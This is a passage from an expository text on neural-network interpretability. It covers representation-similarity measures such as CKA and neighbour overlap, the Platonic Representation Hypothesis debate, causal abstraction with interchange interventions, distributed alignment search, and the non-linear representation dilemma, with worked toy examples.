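The last entry matters for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because their training minimises this error. Stretching the activations unevenly therefore gives an SAE a different target and may give it different latents. Without the penalty on using too many latents, anyone could mix the latents together and adjust the dictionary to compensate. The penalty rules out all such mixtures except reorderings and changes of sign. It therefore gives the SAE a privileged basis, which comes from the researchers' choice of penalty rather than from the network.

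### A metric from the vocabulary

Calling two features close in a way that doesn't depend on the coordinates requires choosing a metric, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed one called the *causal inner product*.

At the end of a language model, the context has a vector λ(*x*) and each possible next token has a vector γ(*y*). A token's probability rises with the dot product of the two vectors. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states that we can change coordinates with any invertible matrix *A* and keep the same output probabilities, if we apply *A* to the token vectors and the inverse of its transpose to the context vectors.

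Park and colleagues wanted a metric in which *causally separable* concepts, meaning concepts that can vary independently of each other, are perpendicular. Language and grammatical number would be an example, since "dog", "dogs", "chien" and "chiens" cover all four combinations. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives the usual way to compute the metric, which is to multiply each token vector by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, and then use the ordinary dot product. The multiplication, called whitening, makes the vocabulary vary equally in all directions. For two token directions *u* and *v*, the result is *u*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*.

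Because the metric comes from the token vectors, it changes with them. If the token vectors initially vary equally in all directions, so that Σ is the identity matrix, applying the same *D* as before gives a new Σ with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.71, but their causal inner product is 0, just as it was for the original pair. The metric also gives a definite way to turn a probe into a steering vector, which the raw coordinates did not.

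None of this shows that whitening gives the right metric. Whitening would remove the dependence on coordinates whatever the model's concepts were like, and the result depends on the vocabulary, which the developers chose. Yao and colleagues cite an objection by Golechha and colleagues that directions in high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular anyway, and that whitening alone can make them so. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. Almost perpendicular directions for separable concepts are therefore weak evidence that the metric is right. The evidence would be stronger if concepts that *cannot* vary independently were clearly not perpendicular under the same metric.

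### Relations among inputs

Directions in different networks are even harder to compare, since the networks may not have the same number of neurons. Researchers instead run the same inputs through both networks and compare how each network's activations for different inputs relate to one another. For *n* inputs, they can compute an *n* × *n* *similarity matrix* for each network, whose entry *K*ᵢⱼ is the dot product of the activations for inputs *i* and *j*. The matrix's size doesn't depend on the network's width, and rotating all the activations leaves the matrix unchanged.

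*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) turns two such matrices into a score. Subtract the average activation in each network, compute the matrices *K* and *L*, and treat each one as a long list of numbers. The score is the cosine between the two lists,

CKA = Σᵢⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / (‖*K*‖ ‖*L*‖),

where ‖*K*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Shifting, rotating or uniformly rescaling either network's activations makes no difference to CKA. Stretching them unevenly usually does.

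Moschella and colleagues' *relative representations* (2022) do something similar for single inputs. They fix a set of anchor inputs and describe every other input by its cosine similarity to each anchor, so rotations and uniform rescaling don't change the description. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) summarises the underlying idea as coordinates differing between networks while distances and similar relations stay consistent. This is a hypothesis about what training does. As the digit classifier showed, networks that compute the same function need not share these distances.

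*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* compares only the *k* nearest neighbours of each input in the two networks and reports the share that they have in common. Any change that keeps the order of the distances from each input leaves this share the same, even if the distances themselves change a great deal.

A network's function fixes its activations only up to an invertible map, which is a reason to use a score that no such map can affect. But Yao and colleagues, citing a 2019 result of Kornblith and colleagues, point out that such a score can become trivial when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs. If the activations for those inputs are linearly independent, an invertible map can turn them into any other independent set of the same size, so any two such networks match perfectly. This is a linear-algebra version of Newman's objection, since with so many maps to choose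 from, we learn almost nothing from the fact that one of them relates the two sets of activations. Researchers who fit a linear map between two networks run the same risk. The claim that the two networks have the same *nearest neighbours* can be false, because it specifies the relation.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that neural networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their main evidence came from giving pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. The more capable the models were, the more the two kinds overlapped in which items they represented as close together.

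In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that some of the apparent convergence comes from the measurements. CKA is above zero even for unrelated activations, and it rises as networks get wider relative to the number of test inputs. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to score high by luck. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, recorded the best match between layers, and counted only the amount by which the true pairing's score exceeded it.

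They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 captioned pictures. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the distances between them, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Some correlation with CKA remains after the correction, and they present their view as a refinement of the Platonic one rather than a refutation.

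In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) noticed that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They added a measure that is global but ignores distances. For each model, they found the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs, and then counted the links that two models' trees shared. The overlap grew with capability, much as neighbour overlap did. They then gave shared links less weight when their lengths differed between models. At a setting where a 10% mismatch reduces a link's weight to about 0.39, neighbour overlap fell to 39% of its original value and tree overlap to 35%. Some fall is inevitable with a stricter test, but the growth with capability also weakened as the test became stricter. On this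 account, the growth depends on whether a measure uses distances, not on whether it is local.

Shi and colleagues, in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute both papers. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and in their tests these links made up about 88% of the links two trees shared, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeats a local one. They also argue that the correction behind the Aristotelian result can itself create a trend. The chance level of CKA depends on how many dimensions a layer effectively uses, so picking the best layer before correcting can subtract too much from the larger models. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, this procedure turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When they instead compared models at the middle or last layer, using Huh and colleagues' preprocessing, the corrected CKA's trend with language-model size kept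 its sign. They regard global convergence as an open question.

Koepke and colleagues (2026) found that the neighbour overlap collapses on much larger test sets if *k* stays the same. According to Shi and colleagues, this is partly because the test becomes finer. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1%, but ten out of a million are the closest 0.001%. It seems fairly well established that more capable vision and language models are more alike, at a coarse scale, in which inputs they place close together. It is unclear whether their overall geometry is also more alike.

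### Shared relations or shared objects

Convergence in these scores doesn't show that different networks contain the same features. Rotating all of one network's activations turns each neuron into a mixture of the old ones, but leaves CKA, neighbour overlap and tree overlap exactly the same. These measures therefore can't establish that two networks have matching neurons.

A second theorem of Shi and colleagues shows how networks could share relations and little else. In an idealised setting, two networks train on the same kind of data with different contrastive objectives, which reward a network for placing matching inputs close together. With enough data, both learn the same relation but represent it on different scales. Squared distances approach *D* in one network and 2(1 − e^(−*D*/2*t*)) in the other, where *D* is now a squared distance and *t* is a constant of the data. If *t* is 0.5,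 squared distances of 1 and 2 in the first network become about 1.26 and 1.73 in the second. The order is the same, so every neighbour list agrees, but the ratio drops from 2 to about 1.4.

The shared relations also may not belong to reality in general. The vision and language models in these studies learned from photographs and text that people produced, so they may agree because their training data agrees. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the concern that activations can correlate with a property without representing it, so some of the measured alignment might be spurious. Gröger and colleagues' shuffling controls for chance correlations, but not for correlations in the data itself.

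There is some evidence that different networks share internal objects. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) starts from the observation that two networks could have the same features but distribute them differently over their neurons. If each feature has its own neuron in one network, and a neuron in the other mixes three features equally, the correlation between matching neurons is at most 1/√3, or about 0.58, even though the features are identical.

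Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to store 64 artificial features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons, with different random starting weights. The paired networks arranged their shared features differently. The researchers then trained a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each network and matched the SAEs' latents instead of the networks' neurons. The match improved sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons but got worse for those with 8, perhaps because those two networks had few features in common. Image classifiers trained from different starting weights also matched better by latents than by neurons in their deeper layers.

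This comparison is closer to the evidence an object claim requires, because it compares individual units and a rotation wouldn't affect the result. But in the small networks, the researchers had put the shared features in the data, whereas nobody knows the true features of an image classifier. The two SAEs also had the same design and the same preference for sparse descriptions, which could make their latents resemble each other for reasons that have little to do with the classifiers. Longon and colleagues used randomly initialised SAEs as a control, which shows the effect of the larger dictionary but not of the shared preference for sparsity. How well latents recur when researchers retrain an SAE on a single network is a separate question.

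Like probing, all the comparisons in this debate, whether of neighbours, distances or latents, measure the networks without intervening on them, so they can't show whether either network uses what the two have in common.

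## How interventions support a causal claim: causal abstraction

Probes can't show whether a network uses the information they find, so causal claims about networks rest on interventions. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner follow the philosopher James Woodward, who explains causation in terms of interventions. On this account, *X* is a direct cause of *Y* if some possible intervention on *X* would change *Y* while everything else stays fixed.

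A single ablation or patch doesn't identify the computation it disturbs. *Causal abstraction* is a way to test a hypothesis about the whole computation. Researchers write the hypothesis as a simple causal model, intervene on the network and on the model in corresponding ways, and check whether the results agree.

### Causal models

A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. Running the model means starting from the inputs and applying the rules in order until every variable has a value. In the simplest case, an *intervention* replaces a variable's rule with a constant. That variable then no longer depends on the others, whose rules stay the same. A neural network is a causal model with one variable for each entry of each activation.

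The main example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) comes from a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of things, such as two shapes and two faces, and judges whether the same relation holds in both pairs. The correct answer is "yes" for two diamonds and two smiling faces, and also for two different shapes and two different faces. It is "no" for two diamonds shown with a smiling face and a frowning one.

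The obvious way to do this is to check whether each pair matches and then compare the results. The causal model of this method has four inputs, *A*₁ to *A*₄, each 0 or 1. The variable *B*₁ is 1 if *A*₁ = *A*₂ and 0 otherwise, *B*₂ does the same for *A*₃ and *A*₄, and the answer *C* is 1 if *B*₁ = *B*₂ and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), *B*₁ is 1, *B*₂ is 0 and *C* is 0. If we intervene to set *B*₁ to 0, it equals *B*₂ and *C* becomes 1, although the inputs haven't changed.

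Correct answers alone don't show that a system works this way. When each input is 0 or 1, *C* is 1 exactly when the number of ones is even. A model that instead compares *A*₁ with *A*₃, and *A*₂ with *A*₄, therefore gives the same answer for all 16 possible inputs. We can distinguish the two only by examining their internal computations.

### Matching interventions at two levels

Let L be the detailed, low-level model, such as a network, and H the simple, high-level one. To compare them, we need two translations. The function τ turns a complete list of values in L into a list of values in H, and ω turns interventions on L into interventions on H. Then H is an *exact transformation* of L if

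τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention *i* in some agreed set, where L_i is the low-level model after the intervention. In words, there are two ways to get a high-level result. We can intervene on the network, let it run and translate what comes out, or we can translate the intervention, make it on the simple model and let that run. The equation requires both to give the same values.

This definition places few limits on τ. *Constructive abstraction* is a stricter version in which each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, and the groups don't overlap. A separate rule for each group translates its values into values of the high-level variable. Low-level variables that belong to no group are left out. According to *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), every constructive abstraction is some combination of leaving variables out, merging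 variables and treating different values as the same.

### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small network that does the two-pair task. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units and one output, and it applies ReLU throughout. The first hidden layer is

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), *h*₃ = ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄), *h*₄ = ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃).

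If the first two inputs are equal, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are both zero. Otherwise one of them is positive, and their sum *p* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ is the size of the difference. Likewise, *q* = *h*₃ + *h*₄ is the size of the difference in the other pair. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(*p* − *q*), ReLU(*q* − *p*), *p* and *q*. The output adds the first two of these values and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others, which gives

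*Y* = ReLU(|*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*)).

The network answers "yes" if *Y* is zero and "no" if it is positive. The subtraction doesn't change the answers for zeros and ones, but with other numbers it lets the network detect that both pairs differ even if they differ by unequal amounts.

To treat the simple model as a constructive abstraction of this network, we match *B*₁ with the group {*h*₁, *h*₂}, *B*₂ with {*h*₃, *h*₄}, and *C* with *Y*. Each *B* is 1 if the two units in its group are equal, and *C* is 1 if *Y* is zero. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the simple model.

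On the base input (1, 1, 0, 1), we now replace *h*₁ and *h*₂ with 0 and 1, their values on a source input that begins (0, 1). This is patching, which is usually called an *interchange intervention* in work on causal abstraction.

| | Base run | After the interchange |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| Second hidden layer | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| *Y* | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | ReLU(−1.98) = 0 |
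| Network's answer | no | yes |
| *B*₁, *B*₂ in the simple model | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| *C* | 0 | 1 |

The network's answer flips, as the simple model predicts. With 16 possible bases and 16 possible sources, there are 256 such swaps for *B*₁, and the model predicts all of them correctly because *Y* depends only on *p* and *q*. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a larger network of the same design, in which each input is one of three shapes. It has 81 possible inputs, so there are 531,441 ways to swap both checks at once, each from its own source, and the simple model again predicts every result correctly.

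For example, the hypothesis that *B*₁ corresponds to *h*₁ alone fails this test. On the base input (1, 0, 0, 0), *h*₁ is 1 and the answer is "no". A source input that begins (0, 1) also has an unequal first pair, so *B*₁ is 0 for both inputs, and swapping in the source's value of *h*₁ should leave the answer unchanged. But the swap sets *h*₁ to 0 while *h*₂ is still 0, and the answer becomes "yes".

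The rival model that compares *A*₁ with *A*₃ does even worse. The inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both set every unit in the first hidden layer to zero, yet *A*₁ equals *A*₃ only for the first. So nothing computed from that layer can represent the result of the comparison. This fact about the network's structure doesn't depend on how we divide the layer into parts.

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, propose a stricter relation than constructive abstraction. Constructive abstraction compares the outcomes of interventions, whereas their "mechanism-level" version also requires each rule in the simple model to correspond to a piece of the network that does the same job. Such pieces are easy to identify in the small network. The units *h*₁ and *h*₂ check the first pair, and everything after the first hidden layer compares the checks. Such a claim comes closer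 to naming working parts, but Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions meet the stricter requirement.

### The same circuit with different insides

Geiger, Harding and Icard also describe a second model of the task, with the same inputs and answers but with internal variables *D*₁ and *D*₂ in place of *B*₁ and *B*₂. *D*₁, like *B*₁, is 1 if *A*₁ = *A*₂. *D*₂ is the final answer, computed from all four inputs in a single step. *C* copies *D*₂, so nothing depends on *D*₁.

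We can convert either model's internal values into the other's. *B*₁ equals *D*₁, and *B*₂ is 1 when *D*₁ = *D*₂ and 0 otherwise. Going the other way, *D*₂ is 1 when *B*₁ = *B*₂ and 0 otherwise.

| Which pairs match | *B*₁, *B*₂ | *D*₁, *D*₂ | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Only the first | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Only the second | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |

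Such a one-to-one conversion is called a *translation*. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that a translated model is always an exact transformation of the original, and they regard the two as equivalent descriptions of the same causal setup. That equivalence may seem wrong here because changing *B*₁ always flips the answer and changing *D*₁ never does, so the models appear to describe different causal relationships.

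They don't, because setting *B*₁ and setting *D*₁ are different operations, even though the two variables always have the same value when nobody intervenes. Setting *B*₁ leaves *B*₂ alone, and setting *D*₁ leaves *D*₂ alone. To do in the *D* model what setting *B*₁ to 0 does in the *B* model, we must set *D*₁ to 0 and also give *D*₂ a new rule, which makes it 1 exactly when *A*₃ and *A*₄ differ. For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), both operations change the answer from 0 to 1. (Ablations needed the same kind of conversion when a network's coordinates changed.)

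The arrows in a causal diagram can change under translation, but the full pattern of which operations have which results stays the same, as long as the operations are translated too.

The simplicity of the interventions does not break the tie, because each intervention is simpler to describe in its own model. Setting *B*₁ takes one constant in the *B* model, but a constant and a new rule in the *D* model. Setting *D*₁ to 0 takes one constant in the *D* model, but in the *B* model it means setting *B*₁ to 0 and making *B*₂ depend on all four inputs so that the answer stays the same.

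We can choose between the two models of an actual network if we have reason to treat some operations on it as basic. In the small ReLU network, setting *B*₁ to 0 means writing 0 and 1 into two hidden units, whatever the input. Setting *D*₁ to 0 means writing the same values into those units and also overwriting the other two with values that depend on all four inputs. If overwriting units with constants is the basic operation, the *B* model describes this network better. This assumption is fair in a layer with a privileged basis, like this one, but harder to defend elsewhere.

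Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to say that a system implements an algorithm whenever some translation makes the algorithm a constructive abstraction of the system, because this already provides everything one could want for manipulating it. But they also recognise the strong intuition that something built like the *D* model does not really check the two pairs separately.

One proposed test is to see what the system does with new cases. Suppose a child who can do the task with shapes and faces also knows up from down. If the child makes two separate checks, a pair of arrows should cause no trouble, since the child only has to judge whether the arrows match and then compare the results as before. A child who had learned to go straight from four particular kinds of picture to a verdict would have no separate check to reuse. This test could favour one description over the other, but it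 goes beyond the original task, on which the two models remain tied.

The choice of variables also affects what we can say about representation. Philosophers often say that a state represents something only if it carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. *B*₁ meets all three conditions for "the two shapes are the same", since we can set it to 1 when the shapes differ and get a mistaken answer. *D*₁ carries the same information, but the *D* model doesn't use it. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that what represents sameness in the *D* model must be something like an operation we can perform on the model, rather than a component or a set of states. If so, the claim that the *D* model represents sameness doesn't refer to an internal object in any ordinary sense.

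### Searching for an alignment

Nobody designs trained networks so that their units line up with a simple algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with a tiny network that computes "and". It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20°:

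*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂, *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂.

The network outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The hypothesis is that the network stores each input in a separate variable, *V*₁ and *V*₂, and then combines them.

With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), giving *V*₁ its value from the source should make the answer "true". But if we copy only *h*₁ from the source, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the answer stays "false", so *V*₁ is not the first hidden unit. If we undo the rotation before copying, the base becomes (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), and copying the first coordinate gives (1, 1). Rotating this by 20° again gives hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true", so the network does encode *V*₁, but across both hidden units.

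*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds such rotations automatically. Researchers choose an algorithm, a layer and the number of dimensions for each of the algorithm's variables. For many pairs of base and source inputs, DAS rotates the activations, swaps the chosen coordinates, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the network's output with what the algorithm predicts and adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to reduce the error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends DAS to learn the number of dimensions too, and applies it to the language model Alpaca.

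*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because researchers start with an algorithm and then look for a part of the network that matches it. The search can show that the algorithm fits, but it doesn't test other algorithms that might also fit.

The usual measure of fit is *interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

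IIA = (swaps with the predicted output) / (all swaps tried).

If the base and the source are always the same input, nothing really changes and IIA is just ordinary accuracy.

In the "and" network, there are 16 combinations of base and source. Matching *V*₁ with the correctly rotated coordinate gives an IIA of 100%. Incorrectly matching it with *h*₁ still gives the predicted output in 15 of the 16 cases, an IIA of 94%. Swapping something that the network never uses would score 75%, because the answer should stay the same in 12 of the 16 cases. The *h*₁ alignment gets three of the other four right. A high IIA therefore means little without a baseline, and it can depend heavily on which inputs the researchers sampled.

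### What a high score licenses

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a small network on the two-pair task, used DAS to test the *B* model, and found an alignment with an IIA of 100%. They also fine-tuned a pretrained language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "dog" in one and "mammal" in the other. Using DAS, they again found an alignment with an IIA of 100%, this time for an algorithm whose one internal variable records whether the first word entails the second.

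They interpret the two results differently despite the identical scores. In the language model, they could split the subspace that DAS had found into two parts, one for the identity of each word. Swapping the whole subspace swaps both words and therefore the entailment relation between them, which later layers can compute from the words. The output depended on this subspace as the algorithm specified, but the subspace stored the identities of the two words rather than whether one entails the other. In the other network, they could not split the subspaces into the separate items of each pair, and they concluded that this network does compute whether the items match.

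A perfect score thus supports the claim that, for inputs like those tested, the network's output responds to changes in the subspace as the algorithm's output responds to changes in the variable. This structural claim rules out, for example, that the subspace merely correlates with the variable while another part of the network determines the output. But it doesn't establish that the variable is one of the network's own units, or that the subspace contains nothing more detailed.

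It also doesn't guarantee that the experiment kept the network's activations in their normal range. Each half of a patched activation comes from a real input, but the combination may not. In the small ReLU network, copying only *h*₁ from an input that begins (1, 0) into one that begins (0, 1) sets both *h*₁ and *h*₂ to 1, which no input of zeros and ones could do. The network still produces an output, and that output counts as correct under the mistaken alignment of *B*₁ with *h*₁. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with this problem in real networks. It describes DAS as dividing activations into subspaces for the algorithm's variables and a leftover subspace that should have no effect on behaviour.

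Which model DAS favours also depends on the restriction to rotations. If a layer stores *B*₁ and *B*₂ along two separate axes, no rotation produces *D*₂, because *D*₂ is not a weighted sum of the other two. DAS would then favour the *B* model, but only because researchers had decided in advance to allow nothing except rotations. If they allowed any translation, however complex, they could match almost any algorithm to almost any network.

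Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues worry that allowing only linear maps is too strict. Researchers have found small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length. When the vectors for several symbols are added together, no rotation can separate them. But as of 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model in which anyone had found a causal variable stored non-linearly.

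They also think simple maps are more likely to pick out variables that the network will keep using when its inputs change. They cite Huang and colleagues, who located variables using only linear maps and found that these variables helped predict how language models would behave on altered versions of a task. One such task asks whether a price lies between two numbers, and an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira. Such predictions are better evidence than a high IIA on the inputs used for the search, since a flexible enough alignment could have fitted those inputs by accident.

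## Why almost any algorithm can be matched to almost any network

A high score on interchange interventions shows that an algorithm fits a network under some translation between the two. If researchers may use any translation, a perfect fit almost always exists, so we learn very little about the network from finding one. Philosophers ran into the same problem decades ago, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

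### Tea and traffic lights

On an early account, an object runs a program if we can match its physical states to the program's states so that the object goes through them in the right order. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this makes it trivial to say that an object runs a program. Suppose a cup of tea is cooling, and a program for a traffic light goes from green to amber to red and back to green. If we call the tea's state in the first minute "green", in the second "amber", in the third "red" and in the fourth "green" again, the tea runs the program by this definition. It also runs every other program of this kind, because it is never at the same temperature twice and we can label each temperature as we please.

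David Chalmers replied that an object implements a program only if it has parts that correspond to the parts of the program's state, and those parts affect one another as the program specifies, including in situations that never came up. One run in the right order isn't enough. If the traffic light has a button that always turns it red, there must be something we could do to the tea that would put it in its "red" state at any moment, and labeling the tea's states doesn't ensure that there is.

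Causal abstraction makes this reply precise. On the account of implementation that Geiger, Harding and Icard favour, the algorithm has to predict what happens after every permitted intervention, a requirement the tea falls far short of. But their account allows any translation between the algorithm and the system, which is enough to let almost any algorithm match almost any network again.

### Five assumptions and a lookup table

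Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions, some alignment map makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network. An alignment map here is any function that turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of new variables and that another function can undo. The interventions are interchange interventions on these new variables. The assumptions are:

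1. One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with finite strings of text.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has activations that would lead to it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one to spare in every layer.
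5. The network gives the correct answer for every input.

The two-pair task shows how such a map can exist. The usual algorithm checks each pair separately, but the rival algorithm compares *A*₁ with *A*₃ and *A*₂ with *A*₄ and gives the same answers. Let *E*₁ be the rival's first check, which is 1 if *A*₁ = *A*₃ and 0 otherwise. Take any network that does the task and has a layer with a different activation for each of the 16 inputs. We can map each activation to the value of *E*₁ for its input, so the layer counts as storing *E*₁ under this map, however the network actually does the task.

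We number the inputs from 1 to 16 and define the alignment map so that it turns each of the 16 activations into a pair, the value of *E*₁ for that input and the input's number. For the base input (1, 1, 0, 1), *E*₁ is 0 and the network outputs "no". If we swap in *E*₁ = 1 from the source (0, 0, 0, 0), we get a pair that combines *E*₁ = 1 with the number of (1, 1, 0, 1). No real input has that pair, so we can choose which activation the map turns it back into. The rival predicts "yes" here, so we choose a spare activation that the rest of the network turns into "yes". Once we do this for all 16 such pairs, all 256 possible swaps give the output that the rival predicts, and the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%.

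The network contributes very little to this result. It gives different inputs different activations, produces the correct ordinary answers, and has spare activations for both outputs. Everything specific to the rival is in the map, which amounts to a table of the rival's answers. The full proof works similarly, layer by layer, and uses the spare neurons to carry the information that later layers' maps need.

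Some structural claims hold even with this much freedom. The first hidden layer of the small hand-built network violates the second assumption because it has lost the information that *E*₁ requires, and no map can recover it. Transformers provide less evidence of this kind because, with random real-valued weights, they almost surely keep all inputs distinct. The third assumption is less certain to hold. A language model with a large vocabulary could in theory have words that no activation would make it choose, though this seems rare in practice.

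The theorem proves only that a map exists. Finding it could require complete knowledge of the activations and of everything the later layers do with them, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. The proof does not imply that a researcher could learn the map from a limited number of examples, or that it would work on other inputs.

### Trained maps on untrained networks

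Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of alignment map to see what researchers can learn in practice. The simplest assigns whole neurons to variables. The linear kind, used by distributed alignment search (DAS), is essentially a rotation. The non-linear kind is a neural network whose computation can be run backwards. Adding layers makes it more powerful.

They first used the two-pair task, with a list of four numbers for each item and a three-layer network that answered more than 99% of cases correctly. With linear maps, the fit to the usual algorithm became much worse in the third layer, as in the original work on DAS. With non-linear maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer. The apparent location of the variables therefore depended on the maps, and the poor linear fit doesn't establish that the network has finished with the two separate checks by the third layer. The most powerful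 maps even exceeded 80% IIA on an untrained network with random weights.

The exception was an algorithm that copies the whole first item into a variable and then computes the answer in one step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. Further tests suggested that the activations contained the first item, but that the non-linear map was too small to use it. So even when the activations contain the necessary information, training doesn't always find the map that exists according to the theorem.

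The second task was indirect object identification, in which a language model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The algorithm records in its one internal variable whether the giver is the first or second of the two names, then outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tried to match this algorithm to four Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task.

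With random weights, all four models reached an IIA of 100%. By this measure, even the two small models, which never learn to name the right person, implement an algorithm for doing so before training. The map is probably doing the task itself. It has access to the whole activation, and it can learn to send each swapped activation to a point from which the random later layers produce the right name.

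In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, an eight-layer map fit nearly perfectly at every stage. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect fit only as training went on. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their score rose at roughly the same pace as the model's accuracy.

Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, but if they allow any map, they can find variables that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*, and they know of no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against how well it fits.

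### Newman's objection with real causes

Newman objected that any collection with enough members has *some* relation of a given pattern. The claim that some alignment map matches a given algorithm to the network is of the same kind. It is even closer to Demopoulos and Friedman's result that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true whenever its observable consequences are true and there are enough objects. The network's correct answers correspond to the observable consequences, and its distinct activations and spare neurons correspond to the objects.

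But Newman's relations could be mere lists of pairs, whereas the causal relation in the theorem is real. If we overwrite the layer with the activation that the map selects, the network does answer "yes". We have made up only the variable that this activation supposedly sets. Requiring relations to be causal seemed a promising answer to Newman in physics, but here it fails unless we also limit which quantities the relations can hold between.

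Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that theorists usually present similar results as good news. According to "internal model principles", any agent that behaves in a certain way must have some internal structure corresponding to that behaviour. We could read the new theorem the same way, but any network that does a task would then contain every rival algorithm as well as the proposed one, so finding one of them doesn't tell us which method the network uses.

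### Why linear maps aren't safe either

Allowing only linear maps is the obvious remedy, but it may be only a partial one. A linear map applies one rule to every activation, so it can't store thousands of inputs as separate entries, as a lookup table does. The Pythia results also look encouraging, since linear maps fitted well only after the model had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this favours linear storage, but admit that they can't justify it formally. In some cases, linear maps were more accurate than the model itself, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task.

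The restriction also requires researchers to assume how a network stores information, which is something they would like to find out. They assume it is stored in neurons when they match variables to whole neurons, and along directions when they rotate first. A study that permits only rotations can't show that the network uses no other form of storage.

Linear maps can also give a wrong answer where they seem to fit. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described one way this can happen, which they called an *interpretability illusion*. Suppose an activation has two entries, (*p*, *s*). The entry *p* is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but the later layers ignore it. The entry *s* is 0 for every ordinary sentence, but a value above 0.5 would make the model write "are". A researcher patches along the diagonal between the two axes, from a plural source (1, 0) into a singular base (−1,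 0). The result is (0, 1), and the model writes "are". The patch worked by using the difference in *p*, which the model ignores, to give *s* a value it never has in ordinary sentences. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the model normally reads number from the diagonal.

Wu and colleagues replied that relying on a direction that has no effect on later layers isn't in itself a sign of error. A network may write a variable along one direction and read it along another at an angle to the first, so part of the first direction has no effect on later layers even though the variable is real. They also suggested that some of the illusions may come from how researchers evaluate interventions.

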